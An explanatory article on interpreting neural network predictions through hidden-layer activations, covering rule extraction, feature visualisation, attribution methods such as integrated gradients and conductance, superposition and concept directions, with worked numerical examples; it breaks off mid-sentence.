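# Explaining a neural network's prediction through its hidden-layer activations

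## What does it mean to explain a prediction through a hidden layer?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of weighted sums. It can have from a few thousand to many billions of weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically until the outputs fit a collection of examples. An engineer can print every weight and still not know why the network labelled one photograph "dog" and the next one "wolf".

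One way to explain a neural network's prediction is through its hidden layers, the stages of computation between the input and the output. Such an explanation describes how the input produced certain intermediate quantities and how those quantities produced the output. An explanation simple enough for a person to follow may leave out much of what the network computes, and how much it must leave out is an open question.

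### Layers and activations

*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes the simplest kind of network. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit's state is a single number called its activation. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel. The output layer holds the answer, often with one unit for each possible class, so that the most active unit gives the prediction. Any layers in between are hidden layers.

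A hidden unit computes its activation in two steps. It multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias:

net_i = Σ_j w_ij · a_j + θ_i

Here a_j is the activation of unit j, w_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i, and θ_i is the bias. The unit then applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice when Craven was writing was the logistic function, a_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−net_i)), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1.

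Craven also explains that a network with only input and output units can separate classes only by a linear boundary. Hidden units recombine the inputs into new, "derived" features that make the classes easier to separate. If a network has learned to distinguish ears from leaves in order to recognise a dog, that distinction must appear somewhere in its hidden activations.

The activations of one layer form a vector, or list of numbers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats such a vector, or any part of it, as a possible mediator. In the study of causation, a mediator is a variable that lies between a cause and its effect. Explaining a prediction through a hidden layer means identifying some of these variables and describing how each one affected the prediction.

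### The two halves of the explanation

Take a trained network f and choose one of its hidden layers. Let h stand for all the computation from the input x up to that layer, and g for all the computation from there to the output. Then

f(x) = g(h(x)).

Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, split the network in the same way and call the two parts the bottom and the top. The equation is exact, as long as h(x) includes whatever is carried by any connections that bypass the chosen layer. Information is lost after the split, when someone replaces a vector of hundreds or thousands of activations with a handful of variables and a short description.

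A small network in Craven's thesis shows why splitting a network at its hidden layer helps explain its predictions. It has five true-or-false inputs, x1 to x5, and three hidden units. The unit h1 switches on when x1 and x2 are both true, h2 when x2, x3 and x4 are all true, and h3 when x5 is true. The output switches on when any hidden unit is on. If only x1 and x2 are true, the hidden vector is (1, 0, 0) and the output is 1. The explanation is that x1 and x2 together switched on h1, which switched on the output. If only x5 is true, the output is again 1, but the hidden vector is (0, 0, 1). The hidden vectors show that the two cases produce the same output for different reasons.

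Each explanation of this kind therefore has an input half (how x set the variables) and an output half (how the variables set the prediction), and each half needs its own evidence. Lee and colleagues sort experiments on single neurons by which half they test. For the input half, Kádár and colleagues removed words one at a time from a phrase and measured how much a neuron's activation changed. For the output half, Dai and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They suppressed or doubled the activations of neurons that seemed to hold a fact, such as which country has Rome as its capital, and measured how the model's accuracy on the missing word changed.

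Evidence for one half does not establish the other. Researchers often train a separate classifier to read a concept off a layer's activations, and a high score shows that the information is present in that layer. Lee and colleagues repeat the standard objection that the classifier may have found a correlation the network never uses. In that case, in the notation above, h(x) carries the concept but g does not use it.

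### Why not stop at the input?

Explaining the output directly by the input is simpler than going through the hidden layer, and it works for some data, such as a loan model with ten inputs like income and age, which people already understand. It works less well for a photograph, where the inputs are pixels. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to give a person explanations in understandable terms, and lists what those terms are in different fields. For images, they are patches of the image or visual concepts (colours, materials, textures, parts and objects). A single dark pixel does not correspond to any particular concept. Its effect also depends on the other pixels, because hidden units combine many inputs in nonlinear ways, and Craven points out that one usually cannot determine the effect of a single input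 in isolation.

A popular compromise is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the output. Suppose the map for a "dog" prediction highlights the animal's head. It shows where the influential pixels are, but not whether the network responded to the ears, the texture of the fur or the edge of a collar, since all of these would highlight much the same region. Zhang and colleagues call such maps implicit explanations, and strictly speaking incomplete ones, because the viewer has to supply the reason for the prediction.

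Mueller and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses a request. A variable for toxicity inside the network may have caused the refusal, or the mere mention of a particular demographic group may have caused it. The words in the request could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at what happened between input and output. The difference matters because a model that refuses on the basis of toxicity is much more likely to behave sensibly on new requests.

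None of this guarantees that hidden units are easier to interpret than input features. Craven warned that networks often spread one meaningful feature over many hidden units and use each unit for many features. A single activation can then be as hard to interpret as a single pixel, and much of the later research consists of attempts to compute more interpretable variables from the same activation vector.

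### Precision and understandability

Any such explanation has to meet two standards, precision and understandability. Precision, called fidelity or faithfulness in papers, is how closely the explanation reproduces what the network computes. Understandability, usually called interpretability or comprehensibility, is how well a person can grasp and use the explanation.

An explanation's precision is separate from how easy it is to understand, as two extreme examples show. The first is the complete list of a network's weights. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, Zhang and colleagues put the number of parameters at 62 million. Anyone with the list and enough time could recompute every output exactly, so the explanation is perfectly precise, but no reader would learn anything from it. The second is the sentence "it saw a dog". Every reader understands it, but nobody can work out from it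 whether the network was 60 or 99 percent confident, whether the label would change if the dog's collar were removed from the picture, or whether the network detects muzzles or leashes.

An explanation can fail because its terms mean nothing to people or because it is too long, and these problems have different remedies. Zhang and colleagues hold that size alone doesn't make something uninterpretable. In their view, the Linux source code is interpretable even though it would overwhelm a developer, because its terms have meanings, whereas none of a network's 62 million weights corresponds to anything a person has a word for. Here, understandability includes being able to use the explanation, so the length of the list of weights is also a problem.

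### Rule extraction and its limits

The idea of interpreting a network through its hidden units dates back to 1986, when Rumelhart and colleagues published backpropagation, the modern algorithm for training networks. The network they trained was small enough to inspect by hand. According to Mueller and colleagues, Rumelhart's team evaluated the algorithm by inspecting each activation and weight and labelling the rules that these encoded, which arguably makes theirs the first study of this kind.

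In the following decade, researchers tried to automate the reading by deriving if-then rules that would give the same outputs as the network. Craven gives the example of a single unit with five true-or-false inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. The unit is on when its sum, including the bias, exceeds zero. If x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, the sum is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and neither x3 nor x4 can lower it. So "x1 and x2 and not x5" is a valid rule for the unit, and dropping any condition would make the rule false for some inputs. "Local" methods derive such rules for every hidden and output unit and chain them together, which gives both halves of the explanation in logical form.

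Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, applied this to DNA. One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene. They took rules from the biological literature, built a network in which hidden units stood for the concepts in those rules, and trained it on 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. Two of the concepts were the sites where a protein binds to the DNA, "minus 10" and "minus 35". After training they extracted rules again with two methods:

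- SUBSET, their version of the method then standard, searches for every combination of incoming connections that is sufficient to switch a unit on, and writes each one down as a rule.
- MofN, their own method, groups connections of similar weight, discards groups that make no difference, and writes rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold".

The MofN rules for promoters fit on half a page. A sequence is a promoter if both binding sites are present, and one way for the minus 35 site to be present is for at least three of five named nucleotides to appear in set positions. The rules also show that the network had learned to ignore a part of the original theory that concerned the twist of the DNA helix. Towell and Shavlik named the hidden units on the assumption that training had not changed what the units stood for. They found this usually true in their own networks, but cited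 earlier work suggesting that it may not hold in general.

They judged the rules by comprehensibility and by fidelity, defined as the ability to mimic the network. On the training examples, MofN rules gave the same answer as the network 99 percent of the time for promoters and 93 percent for splice junctions, the points where cells cut superfluous stretches out of a sequence. SUBSET rules matched the network about 87 percent of the time on both tasks. SUBSET also produced far more text, with 322 rules and 1,582 conditions for promoters alone. The MofN rules were both more faithful and more readable because the form "at least M of N" suited what the networks had learned. Within SUBSET, however, matching the network more closely required many more rules, which made the explanation harder to read.

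Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed the field as it then stood. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, credits them with the framework that most later work used, which has four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency between training runs, and comprehensibility. Researchers measured comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions per rule, a measurement of the text that involves no readers. For fidelity Zhou gives a formula:

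fidelity = 1 − Prob{ f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x) },

where f_R is the answer of the rules, f_N that of the network, and x a test example. Accuracy has the same form, with the correct answer in place of the network's.

Zhou noticed that fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the network makes a mistake, because rules must copy the mistake to be faithful and avoid it to be accurate. He argues that when the goal is to understand the network, rules should not be judged on accuracy at all, and that rules that outperform the network are a bad sign. Towell and Shavlik's results support him. On splice junctions, the MofN rules agreed with the network in 95 percent of the cases it got right but only 31 percent of those it got wrong. The overall agreement of 93 percent hid how poorly the rules matched the network's mistakes, which are the predictions that most need explaining.

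Several difficulties had stalled the approach by the end of the 1990s. Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction*, conceded that it had made less of an impact than it should have after nearly ten years of active research.

SUBSET is slow because it has to consider every combination of the connections into a unit. Each further connection doubles the number of combinations, so 20 connections give about a million and 40 give about a trillion. Researchers capped the length of the rules to keep the search manageable, but the output could still be long. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of 23 output units. Zhou notes that extraction is in many cases NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time as the networks grow.

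Local methods also treat each hidden unit as either on or off, but Craven objects that hidden units often use the values in between. Describing units one by one helps only if individual units are meaningful. Because these methods produce a set of rules for each unit, the explanation grows with the network even when the larger network has learned nothing more complicated.

One approach was to ignore the hidden layer. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs, and grows a decision tree that imitates them. TREPAN makes no assumptions about the network's internals, so it works on large networks. Its trees can match the network's outputs closely, but they contain none of the network's intermediate variables, and TREPAN cannot distinguish two networks that compute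 the same outputs in different ways.

Towell and Shavlik had turned a network of 3,000 connections into a page of rules, but AlexNet had about 20,000 times as many parameters. Mueller and colleagues write that at that size the old techniques either could not run or gave results too difficult to interpret, and researchers in the early 2010s turned to heatmaps and other fast methods. Work on hidden units as causes picked up again around 2017 and 2018, when several groups began to force individual neurons on or off and observe the effect on the output.

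## How is such an explanation built, step by step?

Someone who wants to explain a prediction through a hidden layer has to do five things:

1. Choose a layer.
2. Choose the variables that will stand for the layer's activations.
3. Give each variable a meaning that people can recognise.
4. Calculate how much each variable contributed to the output.
5. Calculate which parts of the input produced each variable.

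*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) works through these steps for GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 output classes. For one picture of a puppy and a kitten, it compares the evidence inside the network for "Labrador retriever" with the evidence for "tiger cat".

### Choosing a layer and its variables

GoogLeNet runs the same detectors at every position in an image, so the activations of a hidden layer form a three-dimensional block. Two of its axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the detector, which researchers call a channel or filter. Each cell holds one neuron's activation, which measures how strongly one detector responded at one position.

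Olah and colleagues compared the two labels using the layer mixed4d, the sixth of nine similar blocks in the network. Early layers respond mostly to edges, while the neurons in mixed4d respond to more complicated shapes and to parts of objects, which are closer to how a person would describe a dog.

The block of activations can supply several kinds of variable. A channel, summed over all positions, can show that a floppy-ear detector mattered, but not where in the picture it responded. Summing over all channels at each position can show that something at the puppy's head mattered, but it no longer identifies the detector. Single neurons preserve both the detector and the location, but a layer has tens of thousands of them. Even with only hundreds of channels, Olah and colleagues estimate that a person would need hours to go through all those that slightly affect the output. They also tried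 matrix factorisation, which combines neurons that respond together into a handful of groups but loses some detail.

### Giving the variables a meaning

An activation has an index but no descriptive name. In a blog post announcing the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) write that asking which neurons fired normally gets an answer like "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which doesn't help even experts much.

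To solve this, they paired every neuron with a picture. They made the pictures by feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise the activation of one neuron. The resulting picture shows what that neuron responds to most strongly. A semantic dictionary is the list of these pictures for a given place in the photograph, sorted by how active each neuron is there. For the Labrador, many of the pictures resemble things people have words for, such as floppy ears, dog snouts and fur.

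A picture made by optimisation contains only what activates the neuron. Real photographs that activate it are easier to collect but can be misleading. If a neuron detects collars, most of the photographs that activate it will show dogs, and a viewer may conclude that it detects dogs.

Olah and colleagues preferred pictures to words because words lose information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different ear lengths, degrees of droopiness and surroundings, and labeling them all "floppy ear" would hide these differences. Other neurons may detect familiar sights that have no short name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

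The article ends by discussing how far to trust these methods, and one of its two main doubts concerns the dictionary. A picture is a fair label only if the neuron responds to roughly the same thing in every image. The team found many neurons in GoogLeNet that do, and many others that respond to a mixture of things, such as cats and cars. When a mixed neuron is active, its picture doesn't show which of these it is responding to. The team chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, but didn't know why they were. The Labrador is therefore a favourable case, and the same method may give a much less readable dictionary for another network.

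### Attributing the prediction to the variables

A semantic dictionary lists what the layer detected, including things that made no difference to the label. To find out what did make a difference, researchers use attribution, which assigns each variable a number for its contribution to the output. Olah and colleagues used one of the simplest formulas, activation times gradient:

A_i = a_i · ∂g/∂a_i

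Here a_i is the activation of variable i and g is the computation from the layer to the output. The output is usually the score for one class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The gradient ∂g/∂a_i is the rate at which that score changes when a_i increases slightly and the other variables stay the same.

Suppose that a layer has three variables, with activations of 2 for "ear", 1 for "snout" and 0.5 for "whiskers", and that the Labrador score is a weighted sum with weights 1.5, 0.5 and −2. Then

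score = (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) + (−2 × 0.5) = 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5.

The gradient for each variable is its weight, so the attributions are 3 for the ear, 0.5 for the snout and −1 for the whiskers. These add up to the score, so they account for all of it. The weights alone would not have been enough, because the whiskers have the largest weight in absolute terms but a smaller effect than the ear. The activations would not have been enough either, because the whiskers' activation is positive even though they count against the label. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, raise the same objection to papers that measure a unit's importance by its activation. In many networks activations cannot be negative, so they cannot show that a unit counted against the prediction.

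A channel's attribution is the sum of this quantity over all positions, and a position's attribution is the sum over all channels. In the Labrador example, the channel attributions show that the floppy-ear detector increased the Labrador score. Pointing at the channel displays a heatmap of where in the photograph it was active.

Olah and colleagues calculated the attribution from each position in a layer to all 1,000 classes and compressed the results into a single map. GoogLeNet's pooling steps pass on only the largest activation in a neighbourhood, which produces noisy gradients with a checkerboard pattern. To make the map readable, the team divided the gradient among the neighbours in proportion to their activations and cancelled the checkerboard. The position maps therefore show a smoothed version of the network's gradients and are somewhat less precise.

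The same formula can describe a network's behaviour over many images. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* averages similar activations from a large collection of images, draws a picture for each average, and uses the linear approximation to label each picture with the class that its average activation most supports.

### Tracing the variables back to the input

So far the explanation shows only that the layer represented a floppy ear and that this raised the Labrador score. To explain what earlier in the network activated the ear variable, we can apply the same formula with that variable in place of the class score. The attribution from unit i of an earlier layer, with activation b_i, to the ear variable is b_i · ∂a_ear/∂b_i.

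Suppose the ear's activation of 2 is the sum of 1.2 from a curve detector and 0.8 from a fur detector. The ear has a weight of 1.5 in the Labrador score, so 1.8 of the 3 points it adds come from the curve and 1.2 from the fur. In a network of weighted sums, one could repeat this step down to the pixels and still account for every point of the score.

Olah and colleagues built this layer-to-layer attribution into their display. Clicking on a channel shows which lower-layer channels contributed most to it and which higher-layer channels it supported most. The display doesn't follow every chain down to the pixels. Its heatmaps show where a detector was active. This is usually close to the pixels that activated it, but the heatmaps don't measure those pixels' influence.

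### Changing an activation and observing the result

Activation times gradient is a prediction about what an activation does, made without changing it. A more direct method is to intervene, which means running the network again with the activation set to a different value. In the notation used so far, the indirect effect of variable i is

IE_i = g(a) − g(a with a_i replaced by a′_i),

where a is the full list of activations and a′_i is the replacement value. Mueller and colleagues define it in this order, as the normal output minus the output after the intervention. In the linear example, setting the ear to 0 changes the score from 2.5 to −0.5. The indirect effect is 3, the same as the ear's attribution.

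*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a language model. The model reads "The teacher", and the output of interest is the log probability of "are" as the next word minus the log probability of "is". The researcher first runs the model on "The teachers" and records the activation of one neuron. She then runs it on "The teacher" with that neuron fixed at the recorded value. If the output shifts a lot towards "are", the neuron strongly influences whether the model treats the subject as singular or plural. Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their indirect effects have the opposite sign.

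The replacement value affects the result. It can come from another input, as with the teachers, or be the variable's average over many inputs, or zero. If the ear variable's average is 1.5, replacing its value of 2 with 1.5 gives an indirect effect of only 0.75. That is the effect of this ear compared with an average image, whereas 3 was its effect compared with no ear.

One way to remove a variable is to set it to zero, but *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that a neuron's default value may not be zero. The paper considers zero more suitable for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent, and training pushes its activation to zero on most inputs. An unsuitable replacement value can also put the network into a state that no real input would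 produce, which makes the measured effect misleading.

Interventions are slow because each variable requires its own run of the network. In practice, researchers often estimate all the effects at once with attribution patching, which uses the formula

estimated change in output = (a′_i − a_i) · ∂g/∂a_i.

According to *Attribution Patching*, a post on Neel Nanda's website, estimating the effect of replacing each activation takes two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all activations at once. Multiplying an activation by its gradient and reversing the sign gives a fast estimate of the effect of replacing that activation with zero.

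The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between a_i and a′_i. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the estimate is reliable only when the change is small enough that the function's curvature is negligible, and setting an activation to zero is often a large change. Marks and colleagues nevertheless found it accurate for most latents in a small language model, Pythia-70M. The exceptions were in the first layers, where it underestimated the true effects.

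### Integrated gradients

A gradient measured at a single point can miss what happens elsewhere. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed this by averaging the gradient over a path that starts at an uninformative baseline and ends at the actual input. They called the method integrated gradients and applied it to pixels and words, with a black image or a vector of zeros as the baseline. For the variables of a hidden layer, the formula becomes

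IG_i = (a_i − a′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂a_i (a′ + α(a − a′)) dα.

As α increases from 0 to 1, all the variables move in proportion from their baseline values a′_i to their actual values. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points, often ten.

The attributions always add up to g(a) − g(a′), the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. This property is called completeness. *Salience Maps* explains it by the fundamental theorem of calculus for line integrals: the small changes in the output along a path add up to the total change from one end to the other. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), completeness lets a reader interpret each attribution as a contribution to a portion of the change.

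There is another way to bring integrated gradients into a hidden layer, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call conductance. Their path runs through the input. The photograph brightens gradually from black to its actual pixels, and the hidden activations change along with it, not necessarily in proportion. The conductance of neuron j is

Cond_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂a_j) · (∂a_j/∂x_i) dα,

where x_i is pixel i, x′_i is its baseline value, and f is the whole network. The factor ∂a_j/∂x_i measures how the pixel affects the neuron, and ∂f/∂a_j measures how the neuron affects the output. A single term of the sum is therefore the contribution of one pixel through one neuron, which covers both halves of the explanation in a single number. Dhamdhere and colleagues used these terms to display the pixels that acted through a given filter. One filter in an early layer of GoogLeNet picked out glare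 in several photographs, and another, further up, picked out red regions.

The double calculation was slow, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed by the chain rule that the sum over pixels is unnecessary when one only wants the total for a neuron. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th of n images between the black one and the real one, then

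Cond_j ≈ Σ_k ∂f/∂a_j (at x⁽ᵏ⁾) · [a_j(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − a_j(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)].

At each step, the method multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the output's current sensitivity to that activation. It then adds up these products across all the steps. The total for all the neurons in a layer again equals the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

Integrated gradients also work between hidden layers. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) uses them to attribute each variable in one layer to the variables in the previous layer, and averages the results over a dataset to find which connections matter in general.

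### Where the methods disagree

In the linear example, activation times gradient, setting each variable to zero, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero all give 3, 0.5 and −1. The methods give different results once the network contains a threshold.

For example, a single unit with inputs a and b could output max(0, a + b − 2), which is 0 unless the inputs add up to more than 2. With a = 2 and b = 1, the output is 1.

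- **Activation times gradient.** The unit is on, so the gradient is 1 for both variables. The attributions are 2 and 1, which add up to 3.
- **Setting each variable to zero.** Without a, the sum falls to −1 and the output to 0. Without b, the sum is exactly 0 and the output is also 0. Each variable has an indirect effect of 1, and the effects add up to 2.
- **Integrated gradients from zero.** As both variables grow in proportion, a + b reaches 2 when α is 2/3. The gradient is 0 before that point and 1 after it, so its average is 1/3. The attributions are 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, which add up to 1.

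All of these calculations are correct. Activation times gradient describes how the output responds to small changes at the current point. If a fell by one percent, the output would fall by 0.02, which is one percent of 2. Activation times gradient gives the wrong answer for removing a completely, because the output stops falling when it reaches zero. Setting a variable to zero shows what would happen to the output without that variable if everything else stayed the same. Here the output needs both a and b, so each gets credit for the whole output. Integrated gradients divide the output among the variables without counting any part twice.

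The table compares the three methods on the two examples above and on two outputs with a ceiling.

| Output rule | Activations | Output | Activation × gradient | Setting each to zero | Integrated gradients from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5·ear + 0.5·snout − 2·whiskers | 2, 1, 0.5 | 2.5 | 3, 0.5, −1 | 3, 0.5, −1 | 3, 0.5, −1 |
| max(0, a + b − 2) | 2, 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| min(1, a) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
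| min(1, a + b) | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The third row, based on an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, shows saturation, where a unit has already pushed the output as high as it can go. A small change in *a* makes no difference, so activation times gradient gives no credit to *a*, even though *a* alone produced the output. In the last row, either variable is enough to bring the output to its maximum. Setting one of them to zero changes nothing because the other keeps the output there, so a researcher who tested them one at a time could conclude that neither matters.

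Integrated gradients give a sensible answer in every row of the table, but they depend on the path. In max(0, a + b − 2), if a rises from 0 to 2 while b stays at 0, the output remains 0 and a gets no credit. b then gets all the credit when it rises to 1. If b rises first, a gets all the credit. The shares of 2/3 and 1/3 come from choosing to increase both in proportion. The usual defence of this choice is a set of axioms, for example that a variable gets zero if the output does not depend on it, and that the attributions are complete. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews the proofs that only the straight path satisfies such axioms, and concludes that each proof fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

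Olah and colleagues raised path dependence as part of their second doubt in the closing discussion of the Labrador article. They accepted that many attribution methods were unreliable, and said the whole idea might be flawed when an output results from interactions between variables. They thought attribution between neighbouring layers was safe, because the mapping between them is essentially linear. The threshold example shows that this needs some care, since max(0, a + b − 2) is a single step between neighbouring layers. The methods agree up to the sum a + b − 2 and disagree only because of the threshold. For layers further apart, Olah and colleagues reported that in their experience attributions to high-level features near the output were much more consistent than attributions to the input, but the article gives no measurements to support this.

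Papers also use "integrated gradients" for different paths. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which only one variable moves from zero to its actual value while the rest of the network runs as usual. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this gives exactly the effect of setting that variable to zero, so the scores in the threshold example would be 1 and 1. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses integrated gradients to estimate the indirect effects of all its learned features simultaneously, in ten steps. The features have to move together to get every score from so few runs, and in the threshold example that would give estimates of 2/3 and 1/3 when the actual effects are both 1.

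### How much the choice matters in real networks

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several filter scores on 100 photographs in GoogLeNet. For each photograph, they switched off each of the ten highest-scoring filters separately and recorded how far the score of the predicted class dropped. Activation alone had a correlation of 0.07 with the drop, conductance 0.79, and activation times gradient 0.92. They got the same ranking in a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative, with correlations of 0.19, 0.88 and 0.99.

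They considered the result for activation times gradient artificial, because switching off one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. This similarity makes a high correlation likely, but the score is just as useful to someone who wants to know the effect of removing a single filter.

Conductance did better in their other test. For each of four sets of five classes, they used each score to pick a few filters that seemed important, then trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, the classifier was right 69 percent of the time using filters picked by conductance and 57 percent using filters picked by activation times gradient. With 20 filters, it was right 88 and 84 percent of the time. Each set had only about 100 test images, so the smaller gap may not mean much.

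Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of neurons in a network that recognises handwritten digits. In each layer, they took the 10% of neurons that differed most from their baseline values, reset them to those values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' attributions. Completeness guarantees that these are equal only when all the neurons in the layer change. For the chosen 10%, the average error in the first layer was 458 for integrated gradients and 457 for the plain gradient multiplied by the difference from the baseline. The two methods' errors were also almost equal in the second layer. They warn against generalising from this, because the plain gradient fails when units are saturated. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes contributions back through the network by fixed rules, had a lower error in both layers and took about 15 seconds, while integrated gradients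 took more than nine minutes.

Current work on language models has partly returned to the simple formula. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which multiplies each activation by a gradient from a modified copy of the network, where every nonlinear step is replaced by a linear one that gives the same result on that input. They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs, then kept the top neurons and set all the others to their average values. RelP gave better rankings than integrated gradients in almost all settings, and it needed one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. The test measures whether the chosen neurons are sufficient together, so a method can do well on it even if its score for each neuron is wrong.

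## Which variables should stand for the layer's activations?

The formulas for attribution and intervention work for any variable calculated from a layer's activations, such as one neuron's activation, a weighted sum of all the activations, or the entire activation vector. The explanation describes the prediction in terms of the chosen variables, so the choice affects how easy the explanation is to understand and how much of the network's computation it leaves out.

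Mueller and colleagues compare the candidate variables by their granularity, their number, and whether they are native to the network. Granularity is how small a piece of the computation each variable covers. The number of candidates determines whether a researcher can test them all. Native variables are those the network itself computes. To obtain other variables, a researcher has to train a classifier or a second network on the activations, and that training can introduce errors.

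### The whole layer

The coarsest option treats the entire activation vector as one variable. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the layer's vector from one run into the other, and observes the output. Networks have far fewer layers than neurons, so even a slow method can test every layer.

Copying in the whole layer mixed4d from another photograph would explain very little about the Labrador, because everything later in GoogLeNet depends on that layer and the network would produce the other photograph's label. The test is more informative in a language model, which has a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word), because researchers can use it to find the word and layer at which a piece of information matters. Mueller and colleagues report that researchers have used whole layers this way to study how language models recall facts, and to edit those facts.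 They recommend layers as a starting point for finer investigations, since a layer encodes many features at once and changing all of it often has side effects.

### Single neurons and superposition

A single neuron is the smallest variable native to the network. Researchers can examine neurons one by one without training anything extra. Mueller and colleagues cite work by Bau and colleagues on an image-generating network in which some neurons were responsible for particular objects, such as trees or windows. Bau and colleagues confirmed this by switching the neurons off or forcing them on.

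Most neurons are harder to describe because they are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. The GoogLeNet neurons that respond to both cats and cars are an example. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of a neuron of its own. The activation vector is then a sum

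a = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_m f_m,

where f_j is the direction of feature j, z_j is how strongly that feature is present, and m is much larger than the number of neurons. Most of the z_j are zero for any given input.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts, with the direction (1, 0) for a snout, (0, 1) for a leaf and (0.6, 0.8) for a wheel. The first neuron responds to snouts and wheels, and the second to leaves and wheels, although wheels are unrelated to either. When only one concept is present, later layers can still identify it from the ratio of the two activations. But an image with a snout at strength 0.6 and a leaf at strength 0.8 gives (0.6, 0.8), the same vector as a wheel. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once.

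Such confusions are less of a problem in a real layer, because a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. Many features can therefore share the neurons with little interference. This sharing, called superposition, would explain why neurons respond to unrelated things. It remains a hypothesis because nobody has an independent list of a large network's features to compare with its neurons.

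### Groups of neurons

Combining neurons that respond together can give more readable variables. Olah and colleagues tried this on GoogLeNet, using non-negative matrix factorisation to find the groups. This technique starts from a table A of the layer's activations, with a row for each position in the image and a column for each channel. It searches for two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers and make the error ‖A − WH‖² as small as possible. Each row of H describes a group by how much of each channel it contains, and W gives the strength of each group at each position.

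Suppose the channels are ear, snout and grass. Their activations are (4, 2, 0) at one point on the puppy's head, (2, 1, 0) at another, and (0, 0, 3) on the lawn. Two groups of channels reproduce all nine numbers. A "dog face" group of (2, 1, 0) has strengths 2, 1 and 0 at the three points, and a "lawn" group of (0, 0, 1) has strengths 0, 0 and 3. The explanation has two variables instead of three, and each corresponds to something visible in the picture. If the second point had been (1, 2, 0), however, one dog-face group could not have reproduced both points on the head, and the explanation would have lost the fact that the first looked more like an ear and the second more like a snout.

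The user chooses the number of groups, and more groups preserve more detail. When the table covers a single photograph, the groups describe only that photograph, so the third group in one photograph may be unrelated to the third group in the next.

Another approach is to search for the set of neurons that causes a behaviour. Mueller and colleagues mention sets of neurons that encode gender bias in language models. They say such searches are uncommon because a layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible sets, which is too many to test, and because a set of polysemantic neurons may be even harder to interpret than one. Grouping also doesn't undo superposition. In the snout, leaf and wheel example, the only group of more than one neuron is the whole layer. A factorisation into a handful of groups produces fewer variables than there are neurons, but superposition requires more variables than neurons.

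### Concept directions

If features are directions, a researcher can look for the direction of a particular concept. The resulting variable is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a well-known method called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" label, a researcher would:

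1. Collect pictures that show stripes and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at the chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector v_C that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. This is the concept direction.
5. Calculate how the zebra score changes when the activations move a little way in that direction.

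The last step uses a directional derivative:

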